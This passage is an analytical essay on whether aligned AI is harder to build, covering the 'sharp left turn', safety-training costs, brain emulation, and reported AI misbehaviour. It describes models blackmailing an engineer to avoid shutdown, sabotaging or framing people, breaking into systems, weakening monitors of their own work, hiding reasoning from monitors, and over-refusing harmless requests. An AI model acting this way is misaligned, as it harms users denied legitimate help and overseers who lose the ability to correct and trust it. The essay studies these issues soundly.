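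A commenter on Barak's essay replied more directly that an AI that can't take over has little reason to try, while one that is confident of succeeding does, and that this difference remains even if AI improves in small steps. The commenter allowed for one kind of warning, in which an AI with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway because it expected stronger AIs to come later. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to a critical review of the book, also disputes that gradual progress gives people several attempts.

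Gradual progress would give people many chances to study AIs that can't take over. The value of those chances depends on why the AIs behave well. If they have decent motives, those motives may survive a small increase in power. If they behave well because someone would catch them misbehaving, their behaviour is little evidence of what they would do when nobody could. The argument that people get only one chance also assumes that the first serious attempt to take over would work. If early attempts usually failed, people would get several chances. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists this among three questions that they do not settle.

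### Steps that must come in order

In a 2013 essay on economic growth, Yudkowsky suggested that alignment is more serial than AI development, meaning that more of the work must be done in sequence. Work on Friendly AI seemed to him more mathematical and more dependent on insight, while the builders of an unfriendly AI could cobble many pieces together. He thought the longest sequence of steps would be the work on a theory of stable self-improvement, which would let an AI rewrite itself repeatedly without changing its goals.

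Tsvi Benson-Tilsen expands on this argument in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects reasons why human intelligence amplification (HIA) might make AI more dangerous. He favours amplification and warns that he does not believe all of the reasons as he states them.

One argument is that capability researchers have more places where effort leads to progress. They can always find a problem by looking for something current systems do badly, and they can test by experiment whether they have improved it. But on this view, many of the important alignment problems will appear only in actual general AI. Faster chips and discoveries in neuroscience are also more likely to help someone build a mind of some sort than a safe one.

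Each new idea about capabilities can also be combined with existing ones. If researchers have ten training methods, ten network designs and ten sets of data, an eleventh training method gives them 100 new combinations to try, which they can divide among many teams. Progress in alignment often consists of learning why some class of solutions can't work, which doesn't produce new combinations in this way.

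Benson-Tilsen compares this to the P versus NP problem in computer science, where mathematicians have proved that certain families of proof strategies must fail. Someone who doesn't know those results will probably waste time on a strategy that others have already ruled out. Suppose alignment has ten such constraints, and each independently rules out half of the plausible approaches. A newcomer who picks an approach that satisfies the five constraints they know has a 1 in 32 chance of satisfying the other five. Adding many newcomers would then produce a lot of duplicated and doomed work. Benson-Tilsen isn't sure the comparison holds, because he doesn't know whether mathematicians had to discover the constraints on P versus NP in order.

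One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought that institutions such as peer review already make naturally serial work more parallel, and that this has let mathematicians explore new fields quickly. Another gave the essay's whole chain of claims less than a 1% chance of being true. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable, even a moon landing that has already happened, by splitting it into enough steps. He admitted that the weakest point was the claim that alignment contains insight-heavy problems that parallelise badly, and gave it odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, or roughly 67% to 80%.

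*Economic growth and parallelization of work* argues that growth should make work in any one area less parallel, which would help projects that are hard to divide. This could happen if better tools let each researcher finish a step sooner. This effect would undermine Yudkowsky's case for slower growth, but alignment could still be more serial than other AI research. According to an answer under *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, Paul Christiano appears to reject the claim that alignment is more serial.

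Barak's view of safety work also leaves less room for a long chain. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) says that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem and that safety will take many imperfect layers of defence and a lot of infrastructure. Different teams can build different layers. If four layers each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. But the failures may not be independent, because a capable AI trying to get past them would look for a method that defeats every layer at once.

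The point about traction seems stronger than the point about insight, because it depends only on alignment researchers having less to experiment on, not on a grand theory. It has weakened since 2013, because they can now study models that deceive people or cheat on tests. But if the worst problems appear only in much more capable systems, part of the chain can't start until those systems exist.

### Capabilities that carry over further than values

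In a 2022 essay, Soares predicts that some AI will eventually become good at things far outside its training, such as bioengineering, but that its good behaviour will not extend to them. He calls this a "sharp left turn". Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument in their 2025 book, in a chapter whose title, according to *Resources for Chapter 4*, is "You Don't Get What You Train For".

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI pursues goals that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes much more general. It still judges probabilities as it was trained to, but it is no longer willing to let people shut it down.

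He expects this difference because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and planning. An AI with false beliefs about steel will build bad bridges and bad paperclip factories, so correcting those beliefs helps it whatever its goal is. Nothing similar corrects the goal itself, since an AI can know everything about steel and still want paperclips. And because almost any goal gives the AI a reason to keep running, better planning works against training that made it accept being switched off.

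The main evidence is human history. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of an individual's genes that reach later generations, including those that relatives pass on. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, without thinking about fitness. When their descendants became clever enough to understand fitness, they didn't adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* offers a test for anyone who doubts this, which is whether they would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible.

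Critics answer that natural selection could not have made early humans desire genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model already has a concept of kindness. This is a good objection, but early humans did understand having grandchildren, which comes close to fitness, and they still ended up with curiosity, love of comfort and concern for status instead of a single-minded plan to have more grandchildren.

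Animal breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection. Breeders chose friendly dogs, watched how the puppies turned out and changed their choices, and most dogs are friendly. AI companies can likewise anticipate problems and change their training, and Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance than natural selection had. But breeders are much cleverer than dogs, so their success is little evidence about whether the method would work on something cleverer than the breeder.

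Some writers hold the opposite view, that alignment carries over further than capabilities. It is often easier to recognise a good result than to produce one, so an AI might know that a cure was worth having long before it could find one. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. If people check an AI's work whenever it enters a new area, they can correct its values as it goes. If it learns for years by itself, failures will keep exposing its mistakes about the world but may not expose its mistakes about what people want. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

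Soares's prediction would be hard to test before it mattered, which is a reason to hold it less firmly than he does. He doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence either way, and he admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AIs pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance.

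Soares also doesn't think alignment is extraordinarily difficult. He compares it to other scientific fields that people have mastered, except that they probably have to master this one before they have much experience with general AI. He is pessimistic largely because he believes almost nobody is working on the hardest part. If he is right, much of the gap is due to neglect, and more researchers on that part could narrow it.

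### Sudden jumps and hand-written goals

Many of these arguments date from a time when the people making them expected AI to improve very suddenly and programmers to write its goals by hand. The expectation of sudden improvement goes back to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky later examined in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a question about the returns on improving one's own intelligence. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter compares the process to a nuclear reactor. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement leads to a total of about 1,700 before the process dies out. If it leads to 1.0006 more, the expected total has no limit. Yudkowsky also thought that planning for large jumps was the cautious choice, whether or not they happened.

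A jump could also come from unused hardware. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes a "computing overhang", in which computers keep getting cheaper while nobody can work out the software for general intelligence. When someone does, there is already enough hardware to run a vast number of copies of the AI.

The arguments depend on these assumptions to different degrees.

| Argument | Needs a sudden jump? | Needs hand-written goals? |
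|---|---|---|
| Small target | No | The original version does |
| Computing power | No | No, but training lets computing power help alignment more |
| One attempt | No, but it is weaker without one | No |
| Steps in order | No | Yudkowsky's version leans on them; Benson-Tilsen's does not |
| Generalisation | Yes, in how widely abilities carry over | No |

The jump Soares describes could happen without an intelligence explosion. Humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains, and an AI could likewise become much more general without rewriting itself. But the generalisation argument is much weaker if the AI's abilities spread to new areas slowly enough for people to check its behaviour in each one.

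Even if progress is gradual and AIs learn their goals, three difficulties remain. An AI can understand what people want without caring about it, more computing power does little to fix faults that nobody can detect, and alignment researchers may have less to experiment on than capability researchers do. These are good reasons to expect aligned AI to take longer to build than unaligned AI, but they don't imply that it would take decades longer.

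Gradual progress can also be very fast. In METR's measurements, the length of the tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, a safety team that took two years to understand the newest system would finish when newer systems could complete tasks 64 times as long.

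## Arguments and evidence that the difference is small

People who expect a short alignment gap usually point to how companies build AI today. A language model has already learned human concepts from its training text, so companies can use human feedback to steer it toward behaviour people approve of, and this costs far less than the original training. Customers also want systems that do what they ask, so companies pay for much of this work as product development.

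### Learning values from text

Learned concepts weaken the argument that human values are a small target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete description of decent behaviour would take a million yes-or-no answers. A programmer who wrote an AI's goal by hand would have to supply them all. But if a model has already learned from its training text to imitate about a thousand kinds of character, and one of them is decent enough, ten answers could pick it out, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Real training takes many more examples because developers can't select a character directly, but the model still learns most of the description from text they would have used anyway.

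The same training text also contains bad characters, including a century of fictional robots that turn on their makers. To counter this, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests adding synthetic text to the original training mix so that the model starts with better expectations of how an AI behaves. This improved alignment, worked alongside later safety training and had only a marginal effect on general abilities. It also needed no new algorithms, so a company could adopt it without rebuilding its training process.

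Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He called the choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want if it knew more and thought longer, and what a typical human would want after the same process, "a pretty close call", and said he would probably pick Claude. He is much less confident about future systems, but Boaz Barak is optimistic about those too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more technical reason for hope in *Teaching Claude Why*. They write that "it is possible to do principled alignment training" whose effects extend to situations very unlike those in training.

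The commercial argument is clearest for agents, which act on a customer's behalf. A firm that uses an agent to pay invoices wants it to stop and ask when the figures don't match. An agent that invented a missing invoice to finish the job would be misaligned, and firms wouldn't buy it.

### What safety training costs

InstructGPT's training in 2022 made the model far more popular with users but slightly worse at some standard language tests. OpenAI removed most of that loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work that found similar losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models, for example by averaging a network's weights from before and after the training, reduced these losses the most, though a small loss remained.

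Losses were much larger in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of examples put the same short line of thought before every refusal, while the other used long chains of reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

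| Stage of training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it learned to reason. On a mathematics contest with 30 problems, its score fell from 12 to 4. Since every example contained the same brief line of thought, the model may have learned to stop thinking early. In Leike's terms, the loss of reasoning ability was a large performance tax, while the development tax was very small because the training took less than 15 minutes on eight graphics processors.

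Safety in these experiments mostly means refusing to answer harmful questions, and some of the refusals matter little. For example, one of the questions is what the f-word is in Spanish.

Later work suggests that most of the lost ability was due to the training method. Huang and colleagues had noticed that training a DeepSeek model on the long refusals, which came from a related DeepSeek model, lowered its score on a science test by only one point. It also made the model only a little safer, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether similarity between the examples and the model matters by rewriting safety examples to match the style of the model being trained. With the short refusals, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on the same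 data. The less the examples resembled the model's own writing, the more reasoning ability it lost.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the short refusals and changed how much of the network the training could alter. Ordinary training can adjust every number in a weight matrix $W$. Their method leaves $W$ alone and adds a product of two much thinner matrices,

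$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. With $r = 1$, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary training adjusts 25 million numbers and this method adjusts 10,000. On three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, it made the models about as safe as ordinary training did and left their reasoning close to its original level. One model even improved slightly.

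Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that the method works because refusing is a simple behaviour that needs only a small change, while reasoning is complex enough to survive one. The method no longer worked well when they tried it on a model whose main skill was following instructions. They also left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) discusses a related hypothesis, that some safety training changes a model's refusals more readily than its knowledge or reasoning. The evidence for this comes from selected models and doesn't show that all safety training is shallow. But if reliably serving human values is more complicated than refusing, the ease of training refusals may be a poor guide to how hard it is to train a model to serve those values.

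The largest recent experiment trained models to reason about safety as well as refuse. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, rewarded models for identifying harmful intent, keeping both their reasoning and their answers harmless, making the two agree, and offering safe advice. They also tried to stop the safety training from interfering with other abilities. At each step, let $g_r$ be the change to the network that would most improve reasoning and $g_s$ the change that would most improve safety. If the two conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

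$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose a network has only two adjustable numbers, with $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$. Their first entries have opposite signs, so the corrected safety change is $(0, 2)$, which leaves the first number to the reasoning training. The guarantee is exact only for extremely small steps, but the losses in practice were also small.

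| Parameters | General ability, before and after | Safety, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 to 47.4 | 31.0 to 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 to 64.8 | 44.0 to 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.3 to 73.8 | 60.8 to 94.3 |

The paper gives the 14-billion-parameter model's initial safety score as 65.8, but the eight individual results average 60.8. The method also worked on DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell by 1.3 points.

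The averages don't show all of the losses. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on one coding test and became much too cautious. Before safety training, it refused 4.7% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. After the safety training that produced the scores in the table, it refused 47.7% of them. Extra training on harmless requests cut that to 22.3% but lowered scores on two of the safety tests by about three points. A refusal is as useless to a customer as a wrong answer, so these refusals are part of the tax, but reasoning tests don't measure them.

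Companies can also reduce many known faults without much computing power. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI systems to devise fixes for ten problems, including deception and flattery. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The best fixes largely preserved general ability and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems had public tests, and Chen and colleagues distinguish them from tasks that people find hard to supervise.

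These results give little reason to think that safety training must make a model much less capable. *EvalSafetyGap* reaches a similar view after reviewing evidence from several kinds of experiment, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety reduces usefulness.

### How far trained values carry over

A low alignment tax matters little if the good behaviour disappears in unfamiliar situations, as Soares predicts in his argument about generalisation. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something wrong. It could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

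They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. Then they tried conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice, with no tools to use and no goal of its own at stake. Three million tokens, or word fragments, of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the dilemmas. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader audit of bad behaviour.

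Training on documents about Anthropic's "constitution", a statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. In one experiment, a large set of these synthetic documents, together with fiction about AIs that behave well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't target blackmail. In further tests, the benefit of such documents lasted through later training by trial and error. They probably helped because Claude's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so in the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model relied on what it had read about AIs, much of it presumably science fiction. It behaved even worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude.

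Seven months later, another team at the same company sounded much less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both findings can be true, and the experiments on Claude include examples of each. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on the advice worked only when the advice was good. Claude first rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no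 training.

One reason for this sensitivity is that the same examples can teach different lessons. A model trained to refuse requests to forge a signature might learn that deceiving people is wrong, or only that it should avoid requests about signatures. Both lessons fit the training equally well, but they lead to different behaviour when a scientist asks the model to delete an awkward result. Which lesson the model learns may depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

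So trained values sometimes carry over to situations very different from the training data, but only if researchers find data that teach the intended values, and they can't yet reliably predict which data will. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents work better than chats. They also don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

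This counts against the strongest version of Soares's prediction, because advice about other people's problems changed what the model did when it had a goal of its own. But the dilemmas were fictional, and a model could behave well in them because it noticed that the story was contrived and suspected a test. The models can't have memorised the blackmail scenario, because they finished their original training before Anthropic published it.

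### When agents misbehave

AI agents have also taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into such systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access, had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The tests required running the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers would have had a more restricted system.

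In 2026, OpenAI also published a series of cases of its agents misbehaving, including some where they weakened the monitoring of their own work. Lindsey mentions that AI systems have tried to cover up actions their instructions prohibited.

Companies don't want their products to break into strangers' servers, so these cases are good evidence that customer demand hasn't yet made agents reliable. They are weaker evidence about what the agents value. An agent that switches off a monitor may be trying to escape oversight, or it may just be removing something that slows down the job, like a builder who props open a fire door to carry in timber. The builder has nothing against fire safety, but a careful builder would think about why the door was there. An agent that doesn't think about why the monitor is there lacks part of what people want from it, whether or not it wants power.

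The cases also can't show how common such behaviour is. Twenty incidents would be alarming in a thousand runs but a good record in a billion. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so a company that looks hard for them and reports them honestly may appear to have worse systems than one that doesn't.

### Systems that people can't check

The main objection to this optimism is that evidence from present models may reveal little about systems whose work people can't check. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith separates ordinary, safe inputs from "dangerous inputs", in which an AI could succeed at going rogue. The first of his four steps toward controlling an AI's motives is to make it follow instructions on safe inputs. Nearly all the measurements of safety training concern that step. An AI's refusal to write a phishing email doesn't show what it would do if it could take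 over the company's computers without anyone noticing.

Feedback also becomes less useful when graders can't judge the work, as Leike warned. If an AI designs a chemical process that no chemist can follow, graders will reward designs that merely look safe. More powerful systems may also have new reasons to misbehave. Cappelen and colleagues expect these systems' goals to conflict with people's because resources are scarce and people plan to control the systems. Neither reason matters much for a chatbot that can do almost nothing to gain resources or resist control.

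Optimists such as Barak reply that companies can test each generation before they build the next. Anthropic found the blackmail problem while assessing Claude 4, worked out a cause, tried several remedies and applied the best ones to later models. If the next model is only slightly more capable, the methods that worked on the last one will probably still mostly work. If they don't, the new model will probably be weak enough to correct.

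How far this can continue depends on whether testing improves as quickly as the models do. Suppose each new generation has a 2% chance of a serious fault that the tests miss. After 20 generations, the chance that at least one such fault has got through is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

If tests improved enough to halve the 2% with each generation, the total would never exceed 4%. But if the chance of missing a fault started at 1% and doubled each generation, the total would reach 28% after five generations. Missing a fault isn't always a disaster, since people may find it later and retrain the model. That becomes less likely once a model can hide the fault or resist correction. For this reason, Cappelen and colleagues argue that more powerful AI needs more reliable oversight, and they doubt that people can keep making oversight more reliable.

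At the end of 2026, at least one important test is becoming less reliable, which is reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Researchers have relied on it heavily. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity might make up for this, and Lindsey's team has shifted its work toward them. For now, the step-by-step reply is convincing for the next few generations of models, but it doesn't show that the same methods will work on systems people can no longer check. Hubinger seems to hold roughly this view, since he thinks well of current models but remains "very worried" about later ones.

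### Which kind of difficulty has shrunk

The evidence bears most directly on the cost of each aligned system, one of the five senses in which aligned AI might be harder to build. In this sense, the difference looks small for measurable kinds of safety. Recent safety methods lower reasoning models' scores by a few points at most on average, and sometimes not at all. Excessive refusals are now the larger problem.

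It also reduces the likely total work, because models get much of their knowledge of human values from training that companies would do anyway. But correcting a fault is only part of the work. In the experiments behind *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), evaluation took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion parameters or more, and this didn't include the work of finding the faults. Rare faults take far more testing. By the rule of thumb given earlier, showing that a model fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million tests without a failure.

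There is less evidence on serial work. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025. In November it released Opus 4.5, the first model with the full set of remedies for blackmail. Six months is quick for a fix, but if the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would have grown almost threefold in that time.

Researchers have clearly made models behave better without understanding exactly why their methods work. That is enough as long as they can test the result and try again. It helps much less with the remaining sense of "harder", the chance that the first serious attempt will succeed. The advice that stopped Claude from blackmailing and the advice that barely helped differed by one round of rewriting, and Anthropic learned which worked by testing both.

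## Whether brain emulation or other brute-force routes could come first

Brute-force routes to AI need little understanding of how intelligence works. Training a language model is one, since companies can do it without knowing how the model reaches its answers. Simulated evolution and brain emulation are others, and either would matter a great deal if it produced a general intelligence before ordinary AI research did.

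Simulated evolution needs the least understanding. Programmers would need a virtual world, creatures that could vary, and a test that favoured the cleverer ones. Large-scale learning needs somewhat more, because engineers have to choose a network's design, its training data and the rule that corrects its errors. Copying a brain requires a detailed theory of cells, though not a theory of thinking, because the copiers must know which features of cells affect how the brain works and which they can leave out.

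Learning has advanced much further than simulated evolution or brain emulation. Every leading AI system of 2026 is a trained network, while nobody has evolved a mind in a computer or fully emulated even an insect.

### The evolutionary argument

Natural selection has no understanding or foresight, yet it produced human intelligence. Engineers have both, so it seems they should be able to produce intelligence too, and probably much faster. If they failed, they could rerun evolution on a computer. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this reasoning in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

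Rerunning evolution would take an absurd amount of computing power. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allows for about $10^{25}$ neurons alive at any one time, counting all animals, over a billion years. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so finishing the job in one year would require

$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}$$

operations per second. One of the largest AI clusters of 2024 had a theoretical peak of about $10^{20}$. If computers doubled in speed every year, they would need about 56 years to close that gap.

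Programmers could take a shortcut by selecting directly for intelligence, whereas natural selection mostly shaped other traits, such as immune systems and eggshells. But nobody knows how much this would reduce the shortfall of 17 orders of magnitude, and the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the creatures to live in.

The claim that engineers can match evolution doesn't depend on this sum, but it faces a different objection. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. Suppose intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten according to one theory, and on one in a billion according to another. Under either theory, all such observers would find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so its evolution on Earth seems to favour neither. Evolution may therefore have needed luck that engineers can't count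 on.

Philosophers disagree about whether this objection works. On the self-indication assumption, your own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. The first theory implies 100 million times as many inhabited planets, so if the two theories started out equally likely, it would now be favoured by 100 million to one. On the rival self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist, and then your planet's history favours neither theory.

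Octopuses provide evidence that doesn't depend on this dispute. They can solve puzzles, yet their last common ancestor with humans was probably a small wormlike creature that lived more than 500 million years ago, so complex problem-solving evolved at least twice. People would still have been here to ask the question if octopuses had never become intelligent, so the selection effect can't explain octopus intelligence. But octopuses show only that some of the steps after that ancestor were fairly easy. The steps before it, and the step from a clever animal to a human, could still have been very unlikely.

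The evolutionary argument is therefore modest evidence that general AI can be built without deep understanding, but it doesn't help predict when. The progress of trained networks is now much better evidence for the same conclusion.

### How emulation would work

Brain emulation copies a working brain instead of repeating evolution's search for one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail.

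Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if you asked about a childhood holiday the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the holiday or say that it couldn't.

To make an emulation, researchers would preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Alternatively, they could soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons. Both methods destroy the brain. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of one human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, an eighth of the world's digital storage in 2025, although compression could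 shrink them about a hundredfold.

Next, software would trace each neuron through the images. It can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or join pieces of different neurons. People have to find and correct these mistakes, and until recently this proofreading was by far the most expensive part of the work. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect to which.

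A wiring diagram doesn't show what the neurons do, so researchers must also work out how each neuron and synapse behaves. One of the simplest models treats a neuron as a leaky container of electric charge:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the neuron's voltage, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is its voltage at rest, $I(t)$ is the current from other neurons, $R$ is the neuron's resistance, and $\tau$ sets how quickly charge leaks away. If $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds and the input stops, the voltage moves nearly two thirds of the way back to rest in 20 milliseconds. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. More realistic models divide each neuron into compartments and track several kinds of ion channel in each.

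All these models contain numbers that researchers have to measure or infer. They can estimate some from anatomy. In one part of the mouse brain, for instance, larger synapses are reliably stronger. Other numbers depend on molecules that an electron microscope can't identify, so researchers also record activity in living brains and adjust the model until its activity matches. A good match doesn't prove the numbers are right, because quite different sets of numbers can produce the same activity.

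The finished model would need a real or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out movements. To test the model, researchers could compare it with recordings they hadn't used to build it, or switch off the same neuron in the model and in a living animal and see whether both changed in the same way. Even a perfect copy would drift away from the original because brains are noisy, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting any error smaller than the variation between repeated trials of the same brain.

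Learning may be the hardest thing to copy. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours and days, but researchers can't scan the same synapse in full detail twice, because the first scan destroys it. When Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed for a human emulation, even their more complex model left out these long-term changes. A person emulated this way could perhaps hold a conversation for a while, but couldn't form new memories.

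### From worms to people

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap didn't settle how much biological detail an emulation needs, so its estimates of the necessary computing power ranged from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations per second. In 2024 the supercomputer El Capitan reached about $1.7 \times 10^{18}$, over a thousand times the lowest estimate. The highest estimate is hundreds of billions of times El Capitan's speed. The uncertainty is almost as great now as it was in 2008, because researchers still don't know which details they can leave out.

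Measurement has improved more clearly. By Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate, the rate at which researchers can collect data from individual neurons has grown about a hundredfold since the roadmap. Their survey of five species gives roughly this picture for 2025:

| Species | Neurons | Wiring | Neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten diagrams | About half | Crawl in a zigzag toward a chemical |
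| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading unfinished | About 80%, once a second | Predict activity in an eye-movement circuit |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Those in the upper third of the brain | Reproduce feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, twice a second | Reproduce some activity in a patch of visual cortex |
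| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 with one probe | Run simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

For the human model in the last row, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at roughly a hundredth of real-time speed. But they inferred the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one has. The experiment shows that computers can nearly handle a model the size of a human brain, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could copy a real brain.

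The worm C. elegans is the standard example of how slowly brain emulation has progressed. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, and nearly forty years later nobody had built a complete working emulation of it. One reason is that the wiring diagram leaves out a lot. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the response in 23,433 pairs, signals often didn't travel as expected from the anatomy, because neurons also influence one another by releasing chemicals outside their synapses.

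Schons, the report's project lead, gives another reason the worm has been hard to emulate in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, which is that it is hard to record from. While it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. On this account, attempts to emulate the worm have failed more because data is missing than because of any deep obstacle. That seems at least partly right, but larger brains have the same chemical signals and far more synapses for them to act on.

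### Has anyone emulated a fly?

The most encouraging result comes from the fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons using the same simple equation for each, connected them according to the fly's wiring diagram, and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the ones that extend the fly's feeding tube. Of the 164 predictions they tested, 91% matched experimental results. Wiring therefore predicts a good deal, at least in circuits that produce simple reflexes.

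Whether this counts as an emulated fly depends on the threshold used. The 2025 report calls a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and this one includes 127,400 of 140,000, or about 91%. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a web summary of the same work, requires 95%, so the model would not qualify.

It falls much further short in other ways. Its neurons stay silent unless something stimulates them, its connections never change, and it has no hormones. It can't fly, court a mate or learn to avoid a bad smell.

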